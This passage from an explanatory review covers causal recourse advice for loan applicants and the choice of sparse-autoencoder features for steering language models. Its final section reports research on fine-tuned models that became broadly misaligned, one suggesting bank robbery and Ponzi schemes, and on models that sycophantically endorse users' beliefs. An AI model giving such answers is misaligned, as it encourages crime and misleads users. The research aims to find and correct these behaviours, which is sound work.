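Nobody followed either kind of advice. Karimi and colleagues assumed a causal graph, fitted its equations by linear regression and calculated what would happen if this model were correct. Under that assumption, the causal method cannot do worse than the naive one, because it searches all feasible actions, including the naive one, for the action that works with the least effort. The percentages therefore estimate how much effort a correct causal model could save, without testing whether this model was correct.

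A person who cannot set a variable directly may still change it by changing something else. The causal method did not let the applicant set the repayment period, but the period fell when he asked for a smaller loan. Similarly, nobody can set their own credit score, but it responds to income and savings. A lender is right to leave such variables off a list of actions, but would be wrong to hold them fixed when predicting the next decision.

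### When nobody knows the equations

For real applicants, someone has to estimate the structural equations. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that if an action affects other variables, a lender cannot in general guarantee recourse without knowing the true equations, whatever the amount or type of data it has.

The proof uses two causal models that match on all possible data but differ in what they imply about one person. In both models, X₁ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and X₂ is equally likely to be a copy of X₁ or 0. A background number U₃ is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to K. When X₁ and X₂ differ, both models set X₃ equal to X₂ if U₃ is 0 and to X₁ otherwise. When X₁ and X₂ are the same, model A sets X₃ to U₃ and model B sets it to K − U₃. Since K − U₃ is also equally likely to be any whole number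 from 0 to K, the two models generate identical data, even in a randomized experiment where researchers set the variables themselves.

Suppose a person has X₁ = 1, X₂ = 0 and X₃ = 0. Both models imply that this person's U₃ is 0. If X₁ had been 0, X₂ would still have been 0, but X₃ would have been 0 under model A and K under model B. If a lender approved only people whose X₃ was K, changing X₁ to 0 would lead to refusal under model A and approval under model B. To find out which model is true, researchers would have to observe the same person, with the same background, both with and without the change.

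Knowing the equations may not be enough either. If the person had started with X₃ = 1, both models would imply only that U₃ is above 0. When K is greater than 1, U₃ could have several values, so neither model could predict exactly where the person would end up.

This is a worst case, and it doesn't show how often estimated equations mislead people in more ordinary conditions. Karimi and colleagues tested this on simulated loan applicants, for whom they knew the true equations. They used seven variables, including education, income, savings and loan size, and gave every method the correct causal graph. The simplest methods fitted a single set of equations to the data and treated it as true. When the lender used a linear classifier, advice based on fitted straight lines led to approval for only 19% of people, and advice based on fitted curves for 41%. Both methods did much better with other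 classifiers, succeeding for 80% and 87% of people with a neural network, and for 94% and 92% with a random forest.

The low figures are probably due to the advice recommending the smallest change predicted to get the applicant past the threshold, so even a slight overestimate of the change's effects is enough to leave them short. The average sizes of the recommended changes fit this explanation. On a scale based on each variable's range, they were 15.4 and 15.6 for the unreliable advice and 15.8 for advice based on the true equations.

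Karimi and colleagues proposed two methods that allow for this uncertainty. One assumes that each variable is some function of its causes plus random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. Instead of choosing one function, it averages over many, giving more weight to those that fit the data well. The other makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action on people who share the applicant's values for every variable that the action cannot affect. Both recommend an action only if the model's expected score clears the threshold by a safety margin, which in the loan simulation was

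expected score ≥ 0.5 + 2.5 × standard deviation of the score.

With the linear classifier, the method that averages over functions succeeded for all applicants, and its recommended changes had an average size of 18.0. The group-based method succeeded for 94%, with an average size of 23.7, because its advice has to suit a whole group of similar people. In a smaller simulation with non-additive noise, the group-based method succeeded for 100% of people, compared with 95% for the other method. Much of the reliability comes from the margin. When Karimi and colleagues reduced it, the recommended changes became smaller but failed more often.

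The better method for an applicant depends partly on what the background terms represent. If they are lasting traits, it is reasonable to infer them from the first application and carry them over to the next. If they include circumstances that may have changed by then, the group average may work better. Both methods give the applicant a probability of success, not a guarantee, and the accuracy of that probability depends on the causal graph. They also assume that no unmeasured cause, such as family wealth, affects several of the variables at once.

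### Changing the decision without changing the outcome

All these methods aim to change the lender's decision, which rests on a prediction, for example of whether the applicant will repay. An action can change the prediction without changing the outcome. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) illustrates this with car insurance. If defensive drivers tend to choose minivans, a model will learn to associate minivans with low risk. Someone who buys a minivan to get a better insurance decision will drive as they did before.

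*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) uses "acceptance" for a favourable prediction and "improvement" for a favourable real outcome. "Gaming" means getting acceptance without improvement.

Even a correct causal model does not prevent gaming, as König and colleagues show with a simulated hospital that admits only visitors it predicts to be free of Covid. Half of the visitors are vaccinated, and 91% of these are free of Covid, compared with 9% of the unvaccinated. Among people free of Covid, 95% have no symptoms, compared with 5% of infected people. A logistic regression trained on 2,000 visitors learns to admit everyone without symptoms. Vaccination has a cost of 0.5, and suppressing the symptoms, for instance with cough drops, a cost of 0.1.

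Causal recourse, the method of Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, looks for the easiest action that changes the decision, so it recommends cough drops to everyone the hospital refuses. The model then admits them all, although nobody's infection has cleared. The model's accuracy on these people drops from about 95% to about 5%.

Improvement-focused recourse adds the outcome, Y, to the causal model. It looks for the cheapest action a for which

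P(Y = 1 after the action | the person's data, do(a)) ≥ γ,

where γ is the required confidence, such as 95%. Only a change to a cause of Y can change Y, so the method never recommends changing a symptom.

The person also wants to be accepted, and König and colleagues prove that this follows if the model's average score after the action equals the true probability of improvement. Suppose the model accepts scores above a threshold t, and let η be the probability of acceptance. Accepted people have a score of at most 1 and the rest have a score of at most t, so the average γ cannot be more than η + (1 − η)t. Rearranging gives

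η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t).

With a confidence of 95% and a threshold of 0.5, the probability of acceptance is at least 90%. For advice based on group averages, this bound holds with an accurate ordinary model if there are no hidden common causes and the training data included cases like the new ones. For advice tailored to one person, the bound requires a special model that also uses the person's earlier data and the actions they took.

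König and colleagues compared the methods in four simulations, with 200 people in each of ten runs. Two simulations were abstract and had three variables. In one, all the variables were causes of the outcome, and in the other, one was an effect of it. In the third simulation, an employer predicted programming skill from degrees, experience and activity on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code and record each change as a "commit". The fourth was a larger version of the Covid example. The table gives results for advice tailored to the individual, with a target confidence of 95% for the two causal methods. The "other models" were retrained on the original data and had similar accuracy. Costs are comparable only within a simulation.

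| Simulation | Method | Improved (%) | Accepted (%) | Accepted by other models (%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | Counterfactual explanation | 41 | 100 | 60 | 3.08 |
| Causes only | Causal recourse | 49 | 100 | 67 | 2.44 |
| Causes only | Improvement-focused | 95 | 100 | 99 | 4.08 |
| Causes and an effect | Counterfactual explanation | 17 | 98 | 67 | 2.28 |
| Causes and an effect | Causal recourse | 23 | 100 | 73 | 2.18 |
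| Causes and an effect | Improvement-focused | 96 | 98 | 98 | 3.32 |
| Programming skill | Counterfactual explanation | 0 | 100 | 76 | 1.34 |
| Programming skill | Causal recourse | 0 | 100 | 66 | 0.11 |
| Programming skill | Improvement-focused | 98 | 98 | 98 | 11.23 |
| Covid | Counterfactual explanation | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Covid | Causal recourse | 0 | 100 | 99 | 0.54 |
| Covid | Improvement-focused | 95 | 95 | 95 | 1.97 |

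In the programming simulation, causal recourse advised people to polish their GitHub profiles. The employer's model accepted all of them, but none became qualified. Improvement-focused recourse advised them to get a degree or more experience, which made 98% of them qualified but took about a hundred times as much effort. That ratio depends on the effort values König and colleagues assigned, such as 0.0001 for each extra commit. Their causal model also assumes that writing more code doesn't make someone a better programmer, although in reality it may well do so.

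Gaming explains only part of the difference. When all the variables were causes, nobody could game the model, yet causal recourse improved the outcome for only 49% of people. It aimed for a score just above 0.5, which means a roughly even chance of a good outcome. Improvement-focused recourse did better here because its advice required more effort from people.

An applicant who only wants the loan might reasonably prefer the advice that is easier to follow. König and colleagues reply that a lender that promises to honour such advice commits itself to wrong decisions, and that without the promise the applicant may be wasting their effort. They accept that gaming can be justified if the model's behaviour is morally questionable. They also note that advice on how to improve does not help someone contest a decision, such as a Covid risk rating based on a spurious association with their country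 of origin.

### Advice that stops working once people follow it

Organizations regularly retrain their models, and the new data may include people who followed the old advice. König and colleagues tested this in the simple Covid example. They trained a new model on 2,000 visitors from before the advice and 2,000 from after it, when symptoms had become a much weaker sign of infection. The new model refused everyone who was unvaccinated, with or without symptoms, so cough drops still worked only for refused visitors who were already vaccinated, about 13% of the total given the rates in the simulation.

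König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, study when this happens. They call advice performatively valid if the people who get past the original model by following it would also get past its replacement. The replacement is the best possible model trained on any mixture of the original data and data from people who followed the advice. They prove that, if there are no hidden common causes, advice can be invalid in this sense only if it changes an effect of the outcome, or if an effect of the outcome influences who gets the advice or what the advice is.

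Taking cough drops changes an effect without changing its cause, and so does using software that makes GitHub commits automatically every day. If many applicants use such software, GitHub activity stops being evidence of skill, and a retrained model will learn to ignore it.

Advice can become invalid even when it recommends changing a real cause, as another example from König and colleagues shows. An employer cannot observe an applicant's autonomy, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. People without a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.55, and people with a degree if it is above 0.45. Among people without a degree, only the qualified are active on GitHub, while everyone with a degree is active. Since 55% of degree holders are qualified, a model with a 50% threshold accepts every degree holder. It refuses only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, whose autonomy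 must be 0.55 or lower.

Suppose the people the model refuses all earn a degree and apply again. Only about 18% of them, those with autonomy above 0.45, are now qualified. If the people who reapply make up a fifth of the applicants with degrees, the qualified share of that group falls from 55% to about 48%. The retrained model then refuses everyone with a degree, including people who never received advice. A degree does help people become qualified, but this advice went only to people whose inactivity on GitHub had revealed their low autonomy. Once they had degrees, they looked the same as other graduates. Improvement-focused recourse tailored to the individual would avoid this mistake if it required a better than even chance of success, because it would predict that a degree would qualify only about 18% of these people.

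Advice that changes only causes is performatively valid if the unobserved influences are drawn afresh before the next decision. König and colleagues give the example of a psychiatric patient asking to spend a day outside, whose risk depends partly on that day's weather. Such advice is also performatively valid if these influences stay the same but combine in a simple way, so that they can be inferred equally well from a person's data before and after the action. Linear equations with added noise satisfy this condition.

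König and colleagues then measured how much retraining affects acceptance rates, using five simulations and one model based on real data about college students, which predicted whether their first-year grades would be above the median. One third of the data for each retrained model came from people who had followed the advice. In the college example, the acceptance rate for these people fell by 81 percentage points after retraining for both counterfactual explanations and individually tailored causal recourse, but did not fall for improvement-focused recourse. In four of the simulations, the acceptance rates for the other two methods fell by 85 to 98 points. In the fifth, they fell by only 1 point for counterfactual explanations and 16 for causal recourse, so advice to change an effect does not always have severe consequences.

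The design of the experiments made large drops likely. Each setting had one cause and one effect, and König and colleagues made the effect easier to change so that the methods would give different advice. They also assumed that every refused person followed the advice exactly. In the college example, they used the real data only to fit a linear causal model with an assumed graph, and they simulated the students' responses to the advice. The theory also guarantees that advice to change causes remains valid in linear models of this kind. The experiments are good evidence that advice can become invalid because people follow it, but they provide no estimate of how often this happens in practice.

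König and colleagues recommend that organizations advise people only to take actions that would improve the real outcome. To do that, an organization has to know which variables cause the outcome, and it cannot learn this by querying its own model. Improvement is also not always enough to get someone accepted. König and colleagues noted in their 2021 paper that the threshold may move if what people are applying for is limited. If a university has a fixed number of places and every rejected applicant becomes better qualified, it will still have to reject as many people as before.

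## Choosing which internal features to steer

Unlike a loan applicant, a researcher who wants to change a language model's behaviour can test an intervention before relying on it. But researchers often choose which SAE features to alter by finding those whose activity varies with the behaviour, and intervene only afterwards.

### Choosing by observation

An SAE can have from 16,000 to more than 130,000 features, so researchers need a quick way to find the few that matter for a given behaviour. They usually use an observational score, such as the correlation between a feature's activity and an output like the probability of the right answer, or the difference in the feature's activity between two classes of text. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, subtract each feature's average activity on texts with negative sentiment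 from its average on texts with positive sentiment. They then add a multiple of these differences to the features while the model generates text. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from activations, turns each feature into a yes-or-no detector at nine thresholds and scores it by its best correlation with the true labels.

A third option is a probe, a simple formula that researchers fit to predict something from a model's activations. If a linear probe predicts the output from one feature's activity, its slope is the difference in output between prompts on which the feature's activity differs by one unit.

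After choosing a feature, researchers usually steer with it or ablate it. Steering makes the same edit on every prompt, while ablation makes an edit that depends on how active the feature is and changes nothing where the feature is inactive.

Probes can find information that a model contains but does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which Elazar and colleagues removed the information a probe had found and measured how the model's behaviour changed. They found that a probe's accuracy did not necessarily reflect how much the model relied on that information. The same problem could affect SAE features that researchers choose by observation.

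### Different effects that fit the same observations

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that observational scores do not in general determine what an intervention will do. Let H be the model's activations on a prompt, F(H) the output of interest and Δ(H) the edit that an intervention adds to H. The first-order effect of the intervention is

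α(Δ) = E[ Δ(H) · ∇F(H) ].

Here ∇F(H) is the gradient, with one entry for each number in H. The dot means multiplying each entry of the edit by the matching entry of the gradient and adding the products, and E is the average over prompts.

Observation alone cannot determine how steering a feature will change a model's output. Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, x1 and x2, and a researcher has seen two prompts. The activations were (0, 0) on one and (1, 0) on the other, and the outputs were 0 and 1. The functions F = x1, F = x1 + 5x2 and F = x1 − 5x2 all fit these data equally well. Every correlation, class difference and probe slope is the same for all three, because x2 was 0 on both prompts. But if the researcher steers by adding 1 to x2, the output changes by 0, 5 or −5, depending on which function the model computes.

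The general proof works the same way. Let V be the span of the differences between activations that prompts produce. If an intervention's average edit points even partly outside V, we can add a term to F that is zero on every observed activation but changes the output along the edit. This term leaves the observations unchanged and can give the first-order effect any value, positive or negative. The proof assumes that the class of models considered is broad enough to allow such a term.

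In real models, steering directions point outside V when the number of prompts is small. Guo and colleagues grouped their prompts by task, answer and length, so that differences in activations would not merely reflect different answers. No group had more than eleven prompts, so the differences within a group spanned at most ten dimensions of a space with thousands. In the median case, more than 99.9% of the steering edit lay outside the observed dimensions. A larger sample could cover more dimensions, so this figure describes the available evidence, not every prompt the model might receive.

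A researcher who has the model's weights can resolve the ambiguity by computing the gradient for a prompt. This takes one backward pass, which works back from the output to the activations, and gives the first-order effect of editing any feature. At least for small enough edits, this gradient-based attribution corrects the error that comes from ranking features by observation, whereas in the loan cases attribution scores were the source of the bad advice.

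### Three ways a probe can go wrong

A ranking by correlation does not state how much the output will change. To get a prediction that they could check, Guo and colleagues used a linear probe and multiplied its slope by the average change that the intervention makes to whatever the probe reads. If ρ is this prediction, the gap between it and the first-order effect is exactly

ρ − α = s + c − e,

where s, c and e stand for three different sources of error. An example of each shows how they arise.

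The term s, called the Stein residual, appears when the output is a curved function of the activations. Suppose the activation x is −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half, and the output is F = x³. A straight line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both. If an intervention adds 1 to the activation, the probe predicts a change of 1 in the output, but the first-order effect is 3.

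The omitted-variable term, c, appears when the edited feature varies together with something else that affects the output. Let H = (X, X), so that the two activations are always equal, and let F = x2. The output rises by 1 whenever the first activation does, so a probe that reads only that activation predicts that adding 1 to it will raise the output by 1. But F doesn't depend on the first activation, so the true effect is 0. Janzing and colleagues described a program with the same structure, in which one of two identical inputs did nothing. An SAE feature could get a high observational score in the same way, by being active whenever a more influential feature is active.

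The last term, e, is the covariance between the edit and the gradient. It is zero for steering, where the edit is constant, but can matter for ablation. Suppose an activation x is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, and F = x²/4. Ablation lowers x by 1 on average, and the probe's slope is 1/2, so the probe predicts a change of −0.5. The gradient is 0 on the first half of the prompts and 1 on the second, so the first-order effect is 0 on the first half and −2 on the second, an average of −1.

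In this last example the probe happens to be right. Ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and leaves it unchanged on the others, an average change of exactly −0.5. The first-order effect is twice as large because the gradient shrinks as the activation falls. The equation for the gap therefore measures how far a probe is from the first-order effect, which can differ from the intervention's actual effect. Experiments have to establish how close these two effects are in practice.

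### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one sparse autoencoder (SAE) at one layer of each. The eleven tasks included naming capitals and languages, giving antonyms, adding numbers and working out which of two people received a gift. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others. They measured the output as the log-probability of the correct answer, expressed in standard deviations within each task.

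The steering experiment used up to ten features per task, those with the steepest probe slopes, for a total of 380 combinations of feature and task. Each feature was steered by a quarter of the normal variation in its score. In all 380 cases, the gradient gave the right sign and was more accurate than the probe. These steps were so small that they typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, and a correctly calculated gradient ought to be accurate over such a short distance.

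Even here, the probes' slopes were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the actual effect. Some also had the wrong sign, which can happen by chance when a slope is estimated from a few prompts. But the signs were opposite in 22 of the 80 cases where both the slope and the first-order effect were clearly different from zero.

Ablation is a harder test because it removes all of a feature's activity at once. Guo and colleagues chose the features using FDFI, an observational importance score that allows for correlations between features. They ablated the features one at a time and compared the actual change on each prompt with the two predictions. They had fixed the design and the criterion for success in advance.

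| Model | Right sign, gradient (%) | Right sign, probe (%) | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe | Correlation with actual change, gradient | Correlation with actual change, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92 | 21 | 0.026 | 0.329 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91 | 22 | 0.097 | 0.216 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93 | 17 | 0.082 | 0.196 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 35 | 0.009 | 0.308 | 0.97 | 0.42 |

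The gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect, and the probe in 17 to 35%. The probe scored below the 50% expected from a coin flip because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as a miss and used a feature's activity only at the last position of the prompt, not because its predictions were systematically backwards. Many SAE features are active at just a few positions. If a feature was inactive at the last one, the probe predicted that ablating it would do nothing, even if its activity on an earlier word affected the answer. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the probe predicted zero or almost zero for about a third of the features and tasks, although the first-order effect was not negligible.

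In a later analysis, Guo and colleagues largely removed this blind spot by fitting probes to each feature's average over all positions in the prompt. The edit left these probes' predictions unchanged in at most 2% of cases. However, the probes still tended to overstate the edit's effect severalfold, and their predictions had the opposite sign to the first-order effect in 16 to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average. The blind spot explains much of the low score in the table, but not the whole difference between the probe and the gradient.

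The gradient predicted the direction of a change better than its size. On the two Gemma models, its correlation with the actual changes was only about 0.6, so it would be less reliable for judging which of two ablations has the larger effect.

### The "Turkish" example

Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected 39 features for the task of naming a country's language. When Guo and colleagues ablated the top-ranked feature, the probability rose only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although that edit was a quarter of the size. In standardized units, the gradient predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224, close to the actual changes of 0.015 and 0.201.

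The 23rd feature had been suppressing the right answer. A researcher who assumed that a feature associated with the task must support that answer would have misjudged both the direction and the size of its effect.

This example shows that the problem can occur but not how often, because Guo and colleagues chose it after seeing their overall results, using a rule that considered only cases where the gradient-based selection had the larger effect. Only one combination of model and task qualified. On two other prompts from the same task, about Lebanon and Italy, the 23rd feature again had a larger effect than the first, but it raised the probability of the right answer by only about 0.01.

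The Italy prompt also shows a limit of the gradient. Guo and colleagues ablated two sets of ten features, one chosen by FDFI and one by the gradient. For each set, the sum of the gradient's predictions for individual features implied that the right answer would become more likely, but ablating the set made it less likely. Ablating only the most prominent feature of each set had almost the predicted effect. As with the backup attention heads in GPT-2, the effect of ablating several components together can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

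### How far the gradient can be trusted

A gradient describes the model near its current activations, but useful steering may require moving well beyond them. Guo and colleagues therefore took the features FDFI had selected and steered them by larger amounts, measured in multiples of each feature's highest activation on the evaluation prompts.

With steering at the maximum, the gradient still had the right sign for about 95 to 98% of features and tasks. The actual effect per unit of steering differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half in 4 to 24% of cases, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, it differed by that much in 65 to 74% of cases. The gradient's prediction was still closer than the probe's for at least 95% of features, but both were poor.

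Stronger interventions also change the model's output more often. Steering at one times the maximum changed the model's top choice for the first word or word fragment of the answer in 5 to 22% of trials, compared with 30 to 68% at five times the maximum. A researcher can rely on the gradient when making small changes to a probability, but changing the answer will often require an edit too large for the gradient to predict its effect reliably.

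Rankings deteriorate in the same way. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether each method ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first. The gradient was right in all 28 when they steered by one standard deviation of the feature's normal variation, in 16 when they steered by its maximum activity, and in 5 when they steered by five times that maximum. A random choice would be right in about 3. FDFI, an observational score, did no better than that, with 2 to 4 correct at every steering strength.

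Guo and colleagues also tested whether the gradient helps researchers choose sets of features to ablate. They used four fifths of the prompts to select up to ten features per task, then ablated those features together on the remaining prompts. Sets chosen by the gradient had a larger average effect than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe slope in all 28 combinations. Their average effect was also larger than that of sets chosen by class differences in 24 combinations and sets chosen by FDFI in 23.

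Gemma-2-2B was an exception, where FDFI's sets had a larger average effect than the gradient's, by 0.21 standard deviations, and class differences did about as well as the gradient. Across all four models, the gradient's advantage over FDFI averaged 0.49 standard deviations, but the 95% interval, allowing for variation between tasks, ran from −0.18 to 1.44, so it is uncertain whether the gradient would beat FDFI on a new selection of tasks. The evidence that the gradient beats correlations and probe slopes is stronger.

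The test also favors features with a large effect in either direction. That is reasonable for finding influential features, but correcting an answer requires a change in a particular direction with little damage elsewhere. Researchers can choose features more specifically by comparing gradient-based scores on good and bad answers, as OpenAI did when it searched for the features behind misaligned answers.

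### Input features and output features

Researchers can also select features by trying a brief intervention on each. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, used this approach to separate features that respond to certain words from features that cause the model to write them.

They first applied the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for tokens (words or word fragments), directly to each feature's direction and listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list. It is observational because it requires no change to the model.

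For the output score, they gave the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and added a large amount of the feature. They then found the token on the list that the model now ranked highest. If this token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary contains N tokens, its weighted probability is

P = (1 − r/N) × p.

The output score is P with the intervention minus P without it. A score near 1 means that amplifying the feature makes the model almost certain to write one of the listed tokens next.

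Two features of Gemma-2 show the difference. One, in layer 8, responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.822 but an output score of only 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues steered with it on the prompt "She saw a", moderate amounts had no visible effect, and a large amount made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". The other, in layer 22, promotes the word "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. The right amount of steering with it made the model write about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess, but too much made the model just repeat "hair".

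A researcher looking for features about primary schools would naturally pick the first feature based on its activity and could easily overlook one like the second. Arad and colleagues sampled features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and found few with both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores tended to be high in the first half of each model, and output scores in the last third. This fits the idea that early layers mainly interpret the text and late layers mainly prepare the next word.

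When the team kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in the steered text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. But the filter and this measure of success depend on the same list of tokens, so a more independent test was needed.

### What AxBench measures

That test was AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025. It gives a model ordinary instructions while a steering method tries to make the answers include a particular concept. A second language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. The overall score, also from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. It is 0 if any rating is 0, so a method cannot do well by making the model repeat one word.

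In AxBench's original results, SAE features did much worse than asking the model to include the concept. Arad and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 concept-feature pairs from layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, with and without their filter. The table compares their scores with those AxBench published.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, published | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT, published | 0.777 | 0.764 |
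| ReFT-r1, published | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, published | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means, published | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, published | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features chosen with labelled texts, published | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| SAE features, new run without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, new run, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

LoRA and LoReFT train a small number of extra weights on texts that contain the concept. ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from labelled examples. The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.

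Arad and colleagues' filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31, compared with their own run without a filter. They describe the result as a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to AxBench's published scores of 0.191 and 0.140. But their unfiltered run had already scored 0.293 and 0.387, and they suggest the difference from AxBench's scores may be due to different instructions or to inconsistency in the model that rated the answers. The comparison with their own run is the better measure of the filter's effect because it holds the rest of the procedure constant.

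Even this comparison favours the filter, because the filtered average leaves out the concepts whose features the filter dropped. The higher average does not help someone who needs to steer towards one of those concepts. Prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers without leaving out any concepts.

AxBench also tested whether better observation would improve the choice of features, by selecting those whose activity best separated labelled texts with the concept from texts without it. This did no better than using the features that came with the benchmark, scoring 0.186 and 0.143 compared with 0.191 and 0.140.

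### Newer results on AxBench

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that looks for the text that activates a feature and amplifies the feature to see which tokens become more likely. The agent writes a description of each and revises them until they pass a set of tests. Both descriptions passed for 215 features of Gemma-2-2B, and for 70.7% of those features, the two descriptions had different meanings.

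Usually the text a feature responds to was still related to the words it promotes. One feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. Another responds to the word "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel", so using it to steer a model toward a story about solitude could give an unexpected result. The researchers found no connection for 7% of the features. One of these responds to the word "progress" and promotes British English forms such as "whilst".

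Liu and colleagues then used the descriptions to select features for 500 AxBench concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. They compared filters by the area under the curve of average score against the share of concepts kept. This is fairer than comparing averages at a single threshold because it accounts for how many concepts each filter drops. Their filter did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than the output score of Arad and colleagues. These figures imply that filtering by the output score was about 6% worse than not filtering. The output score may work less well on the smaller model, or its advantage may shrink when filters are penalized for dropping concepts. Steering was weak in this experiment even without a filter, with an average score of 0.140.

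Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better results from a mostly observational method. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. For every feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity in a post predicted the tag. They discarded rare tags and features with a very low output score, then kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, steering Gemma-2-9B with these features scored about as well as AxBench's published result for LoRA, but below prompting.

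When Jørgensen and Hansen left out the output score, the only part of the selection that involved an intervention, performance fell only slightly. They call this surprising because a correlation does not guarantee a causal effect. The result does not contradict the proof by Guo and colleagues, which rules out a guarantee but allows observation to be a useful guide in particular cases.

Some of the improvement had other causes. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the best strength for each feature separately, whereas AxBench used one strength for all. They also started from the features and kept the topics that matched them best, while someone who wants to steer usually starts with a topic and has to accept whatever features the SAE provides. Prompting also worked better on their topics, probably because a tag like "baseball" is easier to follow than a typical AxBench concept. But the features they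 selected steered better than random ones when both kept their original labels, so the selection itself seems to have helped.

The two experiments had different goals, which may explain much of the remaining disagreement. AxBench tests whether a text includes a concept, so a feature that responds to one part of a topic and promotes another may be good enough. For example, a tourism feature that makes the model mention Malibu has arguably succeeded. Guo and colleagues measured how much an edit raises or lowers the probability of one particular answer. A related meaning is not enough for that purpose, as the feature that was suppressing "Turkish" shows.

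## OpenAI's search for the features behind misaligned answers

Someone correcting an AI system usually wants to change a pattern of behaviour, such as a tendency to recommend crimes, and not just the probability of one answer. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used gradients to look for the SAE features behind two such patterns in OpenAI models.

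One of the patterns was emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o (training the finished model further on a small dataset) to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers on subjects unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. One model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested ways to make money quickly that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

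To find the features responsible, Wang and colleagues first measured the activity of 2.1 million SAE features on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on speech by morally questionable characters.

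Dupre la Tour and Mossing saw two weaknesses in this method. The features whose activity changes most do not necessarily cause the bad behaviour, so the shortlist may leave out the ones that do. The method also requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves.

### Attribution differences

The researchers' alternative needs only the misbehaving model. They used a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer from the model to the same prompt. They then estimated how much each feature had contributed to each answer.

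Let a be the model's activations at one position in the prompt, ā their average over many prompts, and d the feature's direction. Let g be the gradient of the answer's log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. The attribution score is

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d),

a first-order estimate of how much the loss would rise if the feature were set to its average. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged δ over the positions in the prompt and subtracted the good answer's score from the bad answer's. The attribution difference is the average of the result over all pairs. Ablating the features one at a time would take a separate run of the model for each, which is too expensive for about two million features.

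The prompt comes before the answer, so the features' activations on the prompt are the same for both answers in a pair. Comparing those activations would show no difference, and the difference in attribution comes entirely from the gradients. Suppose a feature is 4 units above its average, and each extra unit raises the log-probability of the bad answer by 0.5 and of the good answer by 0.1. Its attribution is 2.0 for the bad answer and 0.4 for the good one, a difference of 1.6. Suppose another feature is exactly at its average, but each extra unit would raise the log-probability of the bad answer by 3 and leave the good answer unchanged. Its attribution difference is 0, even though steering with it might have a much larger effect.

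The researchers steered with the 100 features that had the largest attribution differences. They subtracted each feature from the misaligned model to see if its answers improved, and added it to a separate, well-behaved model to see if its answers got worse. GPT-5 graded the new answers. They did the same with the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two models.

They then used 148 pairs of answers to repeat the procedure for undesirable validation, in which a model inappropriately endorses a user's beliefs. In both cases, more of the features chosen by attribution could steer the models in each direction, and their average effect was larger.

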